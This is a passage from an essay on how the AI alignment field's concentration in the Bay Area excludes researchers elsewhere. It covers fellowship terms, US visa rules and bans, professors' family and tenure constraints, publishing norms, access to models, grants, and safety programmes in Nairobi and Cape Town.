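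An organiser who relies on friends saves time but can also choose badly, and will mostly hear from people who think alike. Lightcone admitted people largely on their standing in the community, and Pace ended up doubting many of them. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or in working out how to get rewarded. Transformer similarly complains that when funders and researchers live and work among each other, a few ideas can come to dominate without proper scrutiny.

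Pace would have preferred to meet many candidates at something like a four-day workshop and then choose a few for longer support. He wanted this to improve selection, but it would also be far easier on academics. A professor can leave a class with a colleague for four days, and a parent can usually find someone to pick up the children.

### Fixed rules and exceptions

Some of these rules exclude people regardless of ability. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship does not accept remote fellows, Anthropic's fellowship requires permission to work in the right country, and MATS does not allow part-time fellows on J-1 visas in Berkeley. Only the first rule follows from an idea about how research works. The other two seem to result from immigration rules or the difficulty of dealing with them, and an organisation with a different sponsor might find a way around them.

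Other rules depend on how much the organisers want a candidate. MATS may let fellows arrive late, leave early, work half-time or stay at home, and Astra very occasionally allows remote work. This flexibility probably lets some good people take part every year who otherwise couldn't. But they have to meet a higher bar. In its call for the winter 2027 programme, MATS says it is open to remote participation for "exceptional candidates". Someone just good enough to win an ordinary place in Berkeley may therefore get nothing if they have to stay in Chicago with their children, which is clearly the kind of unfairness the claim describes.

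Exceptions are also more likely to go to people who know how to ask. A former colleague of the mentor can ask informally whether remote work is a serious possibility, while a stranger who reads "in person" may not apply.

In the second half of 2026, two organisations began offering places designed for established academics. The MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months, and MATS includes machine learning professors and academics considering a sabbatical in the intended audience for its Bridge track. It will take up to 30 residents a year across its three tracks, and applications next open in March 2027. According to cleverhack, residents work full-time, spend at least a third of the residency in a MATS office in Berkeley, London or Washington, and receive $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus help with visas. The lecturer from Recife could spend two months of a six-month residency in an office and the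 rest elsewhere.

Anthropic's new residency is shorter, lasting six weeks, three months or six months, and the six-week option fits easily into a summer. The call for applications, which closed on 22 November 2026, invited professors in quantitative subjects, with or without a background in machine learning. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote participation, especially for short stays, and pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position offers philosophers, economists and lawyers four months on similar pay, possibly remote, but only if they already have permission to work in the United States.

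These terms remove most of the practical obstacles for an American professor who teaches in spring. But Anthropic wants residents who hope to move into full-time work on AI safety, and most of its permanent research jobs require living in San Francisco. A professor who wants to spend a summer learning about alignment and then go back to teach it to new students is not quite the kind of resident it is looking for.

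## United States visa rules and the researchers they keep out

A lecturer in Recife or a postdoc in Nairobi can take up a Bay Area fellowship only if the US government lets them in. For most visas, a sponsor or employer first obtains paperwork for a particular kind of stay. The applicant then takes it to an American consulate, where an officer decides whether to issue the visa.

Visitors generally have to convince a visa officer that they will go home afterwards. A professor with tenure, a house and children at school can do this more easily than a single postdoc on a one-year contract, though the same ties make it hard for the professor to move to Berkeley.

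Applicants who don't convince the visa officer can apply again but can hardly ever appeal. American courts generally won't review the refusal of an individual visa. The federal judge Sorokin (2026) noted this in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* before ruling on a wider visa policy.

### Four routes for a foreign academic

| Route | Sponsor | Length of stay | Can a partner work? | Main limits |
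|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business visit (B-1 visa or visa waiver) | None | Usually up to 6 months, or 90 days on a waiver | No | No job and no US salary |
| J-1 | An organisation approved by the State Department | Up to 6 months as a short-term scholar, or 5 years as a research scholar or professor | Yes, with a permit | Only work the sponsor has approved, and no tenure-track post |
| H-1B | The employer | Up to 3 years at a time, normally 6 in all | Usually not | Work only for an employer that has petitioned |
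| O-1 | An employer or agent in the US | Up to 3 years, renewable without limit | No | Only the kind of work described in the petition |

A business visitor may attend a conference, discuss a collaboration or do independent research. Spending the summer on the host's project is too much like a job to be allowed, even if unpaid. A university or non-profit research organisation can pay a visitor a fee for academic activity lasting up to nine days. That would cover a lecture or the four-day workshop that Ben Pace wanted, but not a fellowship.

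Nationals of about forty mostly rich countries can visit the United States on business for up to 90 days without a visa. A Swiss professor could therefore fly to a workshop at short notice, but a Brazilian or Kenyan professor would need a visa even for an afternoon talk.

The J-1 visa suits visiting researchers best. An approved sponsor, often a university, checks the visitor's qualifications and funding and issues the form needed for the visa application. A small non-profit without this approval has to find another organisation to sponsor the visitor. The visitor's partner can apply for a work permit after arriving, but the permit can take months, so it helps little during a twelve-week stay.

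J-1 visitors may stay until their programme ends. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a rule that would have admitted them for a fixed period of at most four years, after which they would have had to apply for more time. A postdoc on a five-year research visit would have needed this extension to finish, though the rule would hardly have affected someone coming for three months. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that sued to stop the rule, reports that a judge blocked it in September and struck it down on 16 November. The old system remains in force, but the government can appeal.

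The H-1B is the usual visa for a lasting job. Congress caps new H-1B visas for most private employers at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and the government holds a lottery for them. Sorokin explains that universities, their affiliated non-profits and non-profit research organisations are exempt from this cap and can petition at any time. A Berkeley non-profit that qualifies can therefore offer a professor from Zurich a job year-round, while an AI company has to wait for the lottery.

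The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no lottery or annual limit. Applicants without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work and making original contributions of major significance. Most full professors have published and reviewed papers for years, which gives them an advantage over recent graduates.

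The partner of a researcher on an O-1 visa cannot work on a dependent visa. A couple may therefore have to choose between a J-1 visa, which lets both of them work but runs out after five years, and an O-1 visa, which can continue indefinitely but leaves them with one income in the very expensive Bay Area.

### Visiting first and returning later

A professor curious about alignment might reasonably spend a summer in Berkeley, go home to teach, and come back for longer if the work went well. Two sets of J-1 visa rules can interfere with this plan.

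Under the two-year home-residence rule, some exchange visitors must return to their home country for a total of two years before they can obtain an H-1B visa or permanent residence. The rule covers visitors whose own government or the US government paid for the exchange, visitors whose field is on a State Department list of skills their country needs, and foreign doctors who come for training.

The State Department shortened this list in December 2024, removing Brazil, China and India but keeping many poorer countries. The rule would now apply to the lecturer from Recife mainly if the trip were publicly funded, for example by a grant from CAPES, a Brazilian federal agency that funds study abroad.

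The rule does not prevent another J-1 visit, or an O-1 if the researcher applies for the visa abroad. Visitors can also ask for a waiver, often by getting their home government to state that it has no objection, but this takes time and may fail.

The bars on repeat participation can affect people who are not subject to the home-residence rule. Research scholars and professors who finish a J-1 programme cannot start another in either category for 24 months, even if they used only three months of the five years allowed. A separate 12-month bar can prevent people from starting as research scholars if they recently spent six months or more in the United States in another J-1 category, such as student. Time spent as a short-term scholar triggers neither bar.

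Two professors who spend the summer of 2027 in Berkeley on the same project can face different limits on returning, depending on which category their sponsors choose on a form. A professor who comes as a short-term scholar can return the next summer for a full year as a research scholar. One who comes as a research scholar cannot do so until 2029, though another short stay may be possible. The sponsors may not have asked either professor about later plans before choosing.

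Constellation allows visiting fellows to come back within two years, but immigration law may bar them from doing so if their sponsor chose the wrong category. The organisation can easily avoid this by asking about return visits before the sponsor fills in the form.

### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump proclaimed that employers must pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition, arguing that companies were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. Fees had usually ranged from $960 to $7,595. According to the U.S. State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the payment applied only to petitions filed after the proclamation took effect on 21 September.

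The fee applied mainly to people outside the United States who did not already hold an H-1B visa. Employers did not owe it for ordinary renewals or, in most cases, for foreign students already in the country who moved to an H-1B. Although universities and non-profits were exempt from the annual cap, they had to pay the fee unless the Secretary of Homeland Security granted a waiver in the national interest.

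An AI company that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year could absorb such a cost, but a small non-profit would find it much harder. The payment is almost exactly what Astra gives a fellow over twelve months.

Federal judges disagreed about whether the H-1B fee was legal. The immigration law firm Fragomen reports that a judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, and that both appealed. On 8 June 2026, in a case brought by twenty states in Massachusetts, Judge Sorokin struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. CUPA-HR, an association for university human resources staff, says he also faulted the agencies for not considering an exemption for employers outside the visa cap. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the order freed employers nationwide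 from the fee, including universities and research non-profits.

The relief ended after four days, when the University of Michigan International Center (2026) announced on 12 June that the government could collect the payment again while an appeals court considered the matter. Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that the court refused on 24 July to suspend Sorokin's ruling.

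Trump nevertheless extended the order in September 2026, and it now ends on 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026) describes the fee as still blocked despite the extension. Employers do not have to pay it while Sorokin's ruling stands, but anyone planning to hire from abroad has to allow for the possibility that the government will win its appeal.

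*Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that the administration has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265. It would apply only to petitions under the annual cap, so AI companies would have to pay it, but universities and qualifying research non-profits would not. If the proposal replaced the current order, Berkeley's non-profits would regain much of their advantage in hiring from abroad.

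Raymond found that few employers had paid the $100,000. Some may have given up on foreign candidates and others may have hired foreigners already in the United States. Both responses disadvantage the professor in Zurich. The exemption for students favours foreigners with doctorates from American universities, who are also the most likely to know somebody in the Bay Area already.

The payment would be especially hard to avoid for J-1 visitors under the home-residence rule. It applies to petitions for people abroad, and these visitors have to leave the United States before they can get an H-1B. Other visitors can often switch to an H-1B without leaving, in which case their employer doesn't owe the payment.

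### Bans by nationality

For some researchers, a willing sponsor makes no difference. In June 2025 Trump restricted entry for nationals of 19 countries, and in December he lengthened the list. Since 1 January 2026 the United States has fully barred nationals of a different set of 19 countries, including Afghanistan, Iran, Sudan and Syria (mobilework.law, 2025), as well as people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents.

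Partial restrictions apply to 20 more countries according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2025), or 19 according to mobilework.law. The difference appears to be Turkmenistan, whose nationals can again get visitor, student and exchange visas but not immigrant visas.

In the other partially restricted countries, the ban covers new immigrant visas and the B, F, M and J visas used for business trips, tourism, study and exchanges, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) explains. It leaves H-1B and O-1 work visas open. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, is in this group. A Nigerian professor can therefore take a job at a Berkeley laboratory but cannot first come for a workshop or a three-month visit. Because organisers rely heavily on people they have met, few Nigerians are likely to be offered such a job.

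Visas issued before January 2026 remain valid, and officials can make exceptions in the national interest. People with a second nationality can usually travel on their other passport. Living in another country does not exempt someone from the ban, so an Iranian who has taught in Zurich for twenty years but is not a Swiss citizen is still barred.

The restrictions have no fixed end date and can change quickly. Employer Law Report (2025) shows that Laos and Sierra Leone went from a partial to a full ban in under seven months. An organisation that invites a Zambian researcher for next summer cannot be sure what the rules will be by then. Kenya and Brazil were not on the January list, so the postdoc in Nairobi and the lecturer in Recife could still apply.

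### Refused visas and conferences abroad

Nobody publishes a count of the alignment researchers US visa rules have kept out. The best-documented cases come from large machine learning conferences, where alignment researchers also present papers, and some of the worst happened in Canada.

Organisers of the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS 2018 in Montreal said that around a hundred people who had planned to attend were refused Canadian visas or did not get them in time. The following year, when NeurIPS was in Vancouver, the BBC reported that Canada had turned down more than a dozen African researchers. The refusals affected the people the workshop was meant to bring into the field.

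Some conferences have responded by moving or adding sites abroad. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting, which went online because of the pandemic, and met in Kigali in 2023. NeurIPS held its 2025 meeting in San Diego but added an official second site in Mexico City, citing visa difficulties and the growing number of people who wanted to attend. It also endorsed a separate meeting in Copenhagen.

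A second site lets researchers present their papers and meet the other people who go there. It gives them little contact with those who chose San Diego, who probably included most of the Bay Area's researchers. The organisers could not change American law, but the second site was still useful.

There is also some evidence about people who never apply. In *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers accepted at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. Just under half said that a country's immigration policies mattered to their decision about where to move, fewer than named professional opportunities. Around a quarter said that current immigration difficulties put them off.

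The survey predates the $100,000 payment and the latest bans, and it covers only people who had already succeeded at leading conferences. It supports the view that visas affect where good AI researchers go, but it does not measure how much alignment work has been lost. That loss depends partly on how much living in the United States raises a scientist's output.

### Whether the field is responsible

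Defenders of the hub can reply that the government makes these rules, and that it would be odd to blame an alignment organisation such as MIRI for a government proclamation. Many of these organisations would gladly hire the people whom consulates turn away.

The US government sets the visa rules, but an organisation that knows them still chooses where to put its office. Suppose the owner of a lecture hall refuses to admit Nigerians, and a conference organiser who knows this books the hall anyway. The owner deserves most of the blame, but the organiser still owes the Nigerians a reason why no other hall would do. The fact that the owner made the rule isn't such a reason.

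How good an organisation's reasons are for choosing a location depends on what it knew and what alternatives it had. MIRI could not have foreseen the bans of 2025 when it moved to California in 2005. By 2021 its staff had named immigration as a factor, yet every location on their shortlist was in the United States. An organisation that signs a new lease in Berkeley in December 2026 does so knowing about the bans.

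Other countries have visa rules too. Canada refused visas to the workshop's guests, and a Kenyan needs a visa for London. An organisation that moved from Berkeley to London would become accessible to some people and inaccessible to others, including Americans without the right to work in Britain. It would also be farther from the organisations that stayed in Berkeley. The visa rules therefore give a new organisation, or a funder paying for several, a reason to put some offices outside the United States, but they do not show that every organisation should leave.

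Organisations can also do a lot without moving, by sponsoring the visas that the law allows, preparing O-1 petitions for senior academics, and holding workshops in countries that more people can enter. When a fellowship does not offer visa sponsorship that the law would permit, that is the organisation's own choice, though it may have decent reasons, such as legal costs or a shortage of staff.

Sponsoring a short visit would not help the Nigerian professor while the ban lasts. The professor can take part in a fellowship only if the organisers do not require attendance in Berkeley.

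## Professors who do alignment research from their own universities

An American professor in Pittsburgh needs no visa to work in Berkeley, and a Swiss professor in Zurich could probably get one. Both may still stay, because they would lose things by moving that no Bay Area employer can easily replace.

### What a move would cost

A tenured professor can normally lose the job only for serious misconduct, or if the university closes a department or runs out of money. Non-profits and AI companies offer no comparable job security, and it is hard to go back to a university after leaving. *Industry one way street*, an essay of advice to students, argues that people seldom return because companies give them little reason to keep publishing. Baker, a professor who publishes career advice, warns that even one faculty offer is hard to get and that candidates may have to be flexible about location.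 People in industry can more easily choose a city first and then look for an employer.

A professor who resigns may have to leave behind doctoral students and also grants, which funders often award to the university rather than to the professor.

A partner's job can also make it hard for a professor to move. Londa Schiebinger and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 full-time faculty at 13 leading American research universities for *Dual-Career Academic Couples* (2008). They found that 36 per cent had an academic partner and about as many had a partner who worked outside universities. So for roughly seven professors in ten, moving means finding a second job or living apart. The Bay Area is a good place to look for software work, but a partner who teaches medieval history would need an opening in that subject at Stanford, Berkeley or one of a few smaller institutions.

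One former professor lived apart from a spouse while looking for a post in a city she would like, then gave up and went into industry. One benefit was no longer having to drive two and a half hours to see her.

Children also limit moves. *The Mobility of Elite Life Scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) followed the careers of 10,051 elite American life scientists and found that they were unwilling to move when they had children aged 14 to 17. This appeared to hold more strongly for mothers than for fathers. Scientists with recent federal grants were also less likely to move. Grants may matter less in alignment research, since computer scientists have no freezers or mice to transport, but having teenage children presumably has a similar effect.

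Some researchers are attracted by the Bay Area itself. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers gave two main reasons for turning down every university offer, and one was that San Francisco suited both partners. But Zellers was choosing a first permanent job and had no tenure or doctoral students to lose, which makes moving to the Bay Area much easier at that stage than fifteen years later.

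### Sabbaticals, leave and shared posts

Professors can also visit the Bay Area temporarily without giving up their jobs. American universities commonly grant a sabbatical every seventh year, for one term on full pay or two on half pay, and many allow a year or two of unpaid leave. A sabbatical is long enough for most of the visiting fellowships in Berkeley. But it is hard to live in the Bay Area on half pay, and a partner and children have to come along or manage alone. The field also changes so quickly that most of the unpublished work a visitor hears about during one sabbatical will be obsolete before the next.

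Professors who take leave to work at an AI lab do not always have to move. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, and he did much of the work from Austin.

Joint appointments split a professor's time and salary between two employers, which works best when the employers are close together. An unpaid affiliation is easier to arrange. According to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*, Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, is also a member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England. Such an affiliation gives a distant professor colleagues to write to and a reason to visit, but not everyday contact in person.

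### Why Krueger chose a university

David Krueger is probably the best-known critic of how little alignment researchers publish for outsiders. He studied in Montreal, took a post at Cambridge in 2021 and returned to Montreal in 2024. In 2023, while on the Cambridge faculty, he was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

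When Krueger accepted the Cambridge job, he said he preferred it to industry because he didn't much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and did not want a boss. He also thought a professor could speak more freely than a company employee and would be more widely believed. He quickly estimated that an academic could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. If this is roughly right, a field that moves its professors to Berkeley non-profits will have fewer new people to hire later.

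He has used the freedom to speak. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about the risks of AI. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported his view that slowing AI development would not be enough to avert disaster.

Krueger's reasoning drew two good objections. One commenter pointed out that research on language models depends heavily on computing power and access to strong models, which companies have. A professor in that area might find that their only meaningful contribution was training students who then left for the companies. He answered that professors could work with industry, press governments for funding and learn a lot from small test problems.

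The other objection was that the academic route may take too long. In 2021, Krueger himself thought a university post was clearly better only if very powerful AI was at least five to ten years away. A doctoral student who starts in September 2027 will finish in about 2032, so someone who expects such systems by 2029 has little reason to wait for the thesis.

Krueger is an imperfect example of an academic who cannot relocate. He was willing to move anywhere in the world for a job at one of roughly the top 50 to 100 universities. He is an assistant professor, a rank that usually comes before tenure, and his affiliations make him far better connected than most professors. If he still sees a problem with how alignment knowledge spreads, a professor without these advantages probably faces a bigger one.

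### "All the people I want to talk to"

In 2023 Krueger published a short, stylised account of his conversations with alignment researchers who worked outside universities and the big AI companies. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. Transformer lists the three reasons they gave for not doing so. The first was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The second was that they didn't know how to write such papers, and the third was that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

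The first reason applies most directly to the Bay Area, where researchers whose colleagues all work nearby can explain a result over lunch and have little reason to explain it again to someone in Zurich. Krueger replied that the person in Zurich might have expertise the group lacked, and that the group could not know this without reaching more people. He suggested that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read.

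Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that a group builds a moat around its research by not publishing. Anyone interested in the subject has to come and talk to the group, and more skilled outsiders can't show that the work is poor. When commenters objected, he said he wasn't accusing anyone of planning this. He meant that not publishing has this effect whatever the motive.

The most substantial reply came from a commenter who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without submitting any of it for peer review. The commenter thought that, for some projects, preparing a conference paper could halve the research and specialist discussion that got done, and that choosing questions to please reviewers would do even more harm. The commenter argued that alignment researchers, like climate modellers, should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon, and said that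 researchers in computer science departments, including Krueger, were already explaining the field to everyone else.

Another commenter saw no barrier, since anyone can read the post on a public forum for free.

Krueger had defenders too. One argued that researchers were weighing the wrong things, because the author does all the work of writing a paper while other people get most of the benefit. A decision that makes sense for the author can therefore still be bad for the field, on this view. Another defender, who worked in mainstream machine learning, found forum posts harder to understand than papers. A third had shown some posts to people in machine learning, who didn't understand them well enough to call them wrong.

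One participant thought it was no coincidence that both people who agreed with the criticism lived outside the Bay Area. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but Krueger's account would predict this, because researchers without many colleagues nearby notice what never gets written, while those with many notice how long writing takes.

Academics have contributed to the separation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An alignment researcher who spent three months on a conference paper in 2018 could reasonably have expected a cold reception.

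Krueger's critics are largely right that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. A preprint avoids most of this delay because it is posted online without waiting for reviewers, but it still takes effort to prepare. One commenter had helped turn two pieces of forum work into preprints, which meant rewriting and expanding both, and thought the result was clearly worthwhile.

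For a professor in Zurich, whether anyone writes a result down matters more than whether it is peer reviewed, because even a rough forum post is available there the same day as in Berkeley.

### Access to models and a say in the agenda

Professors far from the Bay Area hear about unpublished results later, though visits and collaborators in Berkeley can help. Joining the online discussion is a little harder than reading it. Anyone can post on LessWrong, but membership of its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, depends on earning the trust of existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

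Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the strongest models, and that those without access can feel their work is less relevant. This belief is partly mistaken, because access varies within the companies and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

The gap is wider for information about how people use AI systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies can see: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model through a paid interface but often cannot examine its internals. Companies that partner with academics typically restrict access and require approval before publication.

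Moving to Berkeley would not give professors anything like the advantages of a company employee. Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six leading American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The universities produced 795 of the papers and the companies 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities, including Stanford and Berkeley. If living near the companies gave professors those advantages, these two universities should have come closer. Citations also reflect fame, and the study defines safety broadly, so the comparison is only a rough guide to influence.

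Access to a company's internal models depends more on employment than on location. A Berkeley professor who can take a train to Anthropic's office needs the company's permission to examine an internal model, just as a professor in Montreal does. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London can have an employee's access without having lived in California. The Berkeley professor may get permission more easily through a friend who knows whom to ask, but this is a much smaller advantage than working at the company.

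Professors can also study open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and examine internally. The UK AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. It may differ for other abilities, and these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released. A professor can still learn a lot about how deception arises inside a model by studying one that is six months old, but finding out whether the newest model deceives its users requires access to that model.

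Distance may also reduce a professor's influence over which questions the field takes seriously. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement with the foundation's technical grantmakers, based in the Bay Area. One task is to read the literature, gather opinions from many outsiders, and then draft part of a future call for proposals with a mentor's guidance. A professor in Zurich could be one of those outsiders, but only if someone in California thinks to contact them.

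Such choices affect what academics study. Many took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe dryly explained its appeal in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. His own organisation is in San Francisco, so being based there evidently does not guarantee influence over such choices.

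### Grants that let professors stay

Several funders now pay academics to do alignment research at their own universities. The largest recent effort with published results is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and foundations. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, roughly 7 per cent of applicants. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

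Some of the money went to people who would be very unlikely to move to a Berkeley non-profit. Dirk Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Stephen Morris, an economist at MIT, study how rules and information change what people do when each has private aims. They and their colleagues are using the grant to apply this theory to AI systems. For example, they are studying what happens when designers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with a human employee. Few people in the alignment field have this training. The project is too new to have proved its worth, but it is a good example of the work a single hub would miss if the lost-talent claim is right.

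CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation that helped fund the project, named Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto among the recipients. Jin is looking for safety guarantees based on game theory. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, were among the four Canadian researchers chosen.

The UK AI Security Institute's funding programme may not last. In February 2026 the institute promised another round that summer, but *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty makes it hard for a professor to promise a doctoral student four years of funding.

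Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offers larger sums. In its 2026 call, which closed in May, it invited applications from anywhere in the world for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. It preferred joint proposals from several laboratories, which favours professors who already know suitable partners. It also capped university overheads at 10 per cent, far less than many American universities normally charge. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) announced a smaller grant of $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, who is studying whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour. Krueger holds a grant from the same programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger*.

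Coefficient Giving spends more than either but does not reserve the money for academics. Transformer put the foundation's grants to groups working on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024, spread across non-profits, universities and individuals. A copy of the foundation's fund page, saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, shows a total of more than 480 grants. Neither figure shows how much went to professors.

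### What a grant can and cannot replace

A grant pays for students, computing time and perhaps a term without teaching, and some grants also put professors in contact with others in the field. The Alignment Project can assign recipients an expert researcher to discuss ideas with during their work, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. This is valuable because professors can get this help by applying, without already knowing anyone. Schmidt Sciences pays for workshops and meetings, although it planned to gather an earlier group of recipients in California.

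Other grants are hard to get for a professor who lives far from the field's hubs and has no contacts in it. FAR.AI, a Berkeley research non-profit, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the staff to assess more, though it plans to open public calls. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered money, computing power and office space in a 2026 call, but gave priority to projects whose members would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

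Money also seems to be getting easier to find than grantmakers' attention. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the total on the website of Longview, another funder, rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million by June. If grantmakers have more to spend but no more time to read applications, they will probably rely more on recommendations, which are easiest to get in Berkeley.

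AI companies could give professors access to their internal records, which no foundation can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the Alignment Project, which already offers credits for using models through their ordinary interfaces. If the companies also let some recipients examine internal models under a confidentiality agreement, a professor in Montreal could do work that now requires a job at one of them.

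## Alignment researchers in Africa, Latin America and Asia

A grant that lets a professor stay at home works best where there is research funding, good students and at least one colleague who knows the subject. Professors in Zurich can usually count on these, but those in Nairobi or Recife often can't, so people who want to do AI safety research in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia have had to build their own programmes. Some train people to work on questions already studied in Berkeley. The founders of others think those questions leave out much of what goes wrong when AI reaches poorer countries.

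### ILINA, in Nairobi

In its call for applicants, the ILINA Program (2024) said it aimed to find talented people across Africa to work on large and neglected problems, which then included animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. It offered a twelve-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and paid fellows $3,500 to do a project afterwards. Some alumni had gone on to a fellowship at GovAI, a British research centre for AI governance.

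ILINA has since narrowed its subject to AI and global catastrophic risks. According to the listing *Junior Research Fellowship*, the 2026 fellowship was remote, with occasional in-person meetings. Fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June, then worked at least 20 hours a week on either governance or technical safety from August to November. They each received $5,000, which MATS pays a fellow in a little over three weeks. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an application on the charitable crowdfunding site Manifund, ILINA asked for enough to pay fellows $12,000 each, in line with other AI risk fellowships, and to send them to conferences. A grantmaker there approved the application, but the 2026 stipend was less than half that amount.

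One supporter of the application said they knew the work of Cecil Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, and were betting on the founder. Alex Altair gave much the same reason for choosing colleagues he already knew. People in the hubs can easily get to know Abungu, who has a law degree from Strathmore in Nairobi and a master's from Harvard and is working on a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. A fellow in Kampala with no contacts in the field can therefore get an introduction through him.

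ILINA also has a substantial funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 for ILINA, out of $34.33 million that the fund recommended Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give that year. That is about 1 per cent of the total, though more than the $289,000 for MATS, which has other large funders. The fund had a separate panel for applications concerned with fairness, but it recommended only $79,000 of ILINA's money. The main panel, which included Nate Soares of MIRI, recommended $203,000, and the rest came from an average of all the evaluators' judgements. The panels' criteria overlapped a good deal, but the main panel evidently thought ILINA useful. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, receives the money on ILINA's behalf.

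A group without such backing can do much less. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a volunteer organisation that had taught a course to 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom finished it. Some had started promising research projects, but the volunteers had no money to take the projects further.

A lawyer anywhere could do much of ILINA's research. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven subjects for the programme's fifth round. Three concern the Global South directly: African AI policy, the effect of European AI law on poorer countries, and dangers that advanced AI might pose there in particular. The other four are whistleblower protection, tests of how people could misuse AI, regulation of AI agents, and how existing law applies to large-scale harm. A year earlier, *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* (2025) also included the questions of how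 to get governments in the Global South to take existential risk more seriously and what those governments could do to influence AI development elsewhere.

### A fellowship in Cape Town

Ten fellows spent the first months of 2026 in Cape Town studying cooperative AI, which is about how AI systems and people can work together when their interests partly conflict. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists the foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions abroad. One was Zhijing Jin of Toronto, who holds an Alignment Project grant.

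The projects were technical, and Omer Abead and Akash Kundu worked on questions that don't depend on the researcher being in Africa. Abead worked on a test of whether AI agents can judge when it is appropriate to pass on private information. Kundu studied how agents might come to cooperate because they recognise that they are similar.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship's terms were good by local standards. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights from anywhere in the world. In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), the organisers asked for about $20,500 per fellow. MATS spends nearly that much on a fellow's stipend alone. The organisers also wanted to give researchers facing restrictive visa rules somewhere else to go.

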